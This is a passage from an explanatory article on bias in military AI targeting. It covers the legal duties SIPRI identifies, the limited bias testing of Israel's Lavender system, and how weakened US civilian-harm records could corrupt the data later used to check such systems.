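No treaty mentions bias, but SIPRI argues that existing law requires armies to address it. An operator who acts on a flawed suggestion without considering bias or verifying the target further would breach the duty to take feasible precautions. Negligence may be enough, even without intent to harm. International law also prohibits "adverse distinction", or discrimination by race, sex, religion and similar traits. That rule clearly protects prisoners, but states disagree on whether it covers the choice of targets.

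Public commitments are easier to find than test results. Besides the American promise to take deliberate steps against unintended bias, Blanchard and Bruun cite a 2022 British policy that lists discriminatory outcomes as a particular concern with military AI. The IDF says it verifies Lavender's data but doesn't say how, or whether errors are more common among some groups. The sample check that Abraham's sources described is the nearest thing to a published bias test of a targeting system. People checked a random sample by hand, which is more testing than many systems get, but they reported only one overall figure. If they had sorted the errors by occupation, they might have noticed the police officers and civil defence workers at once. No armed force seems to have published error rates for target suggestions by district or by group.

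Such rates depend on reliable records of who was harmed, and U.S. records have become harder to rely on. In its 2022 action plan on civilian harm, the Pentagon promised standard reporting and a shared data system. It has since cut staff for this work, including on Central Command's team. When the military rejects a claim like that of the man maimed during the Baghdadi raid, the case may enter the data as a correct attack on a hostile vehicle, and engineers who later check that data for bias would count it as a success for the system.
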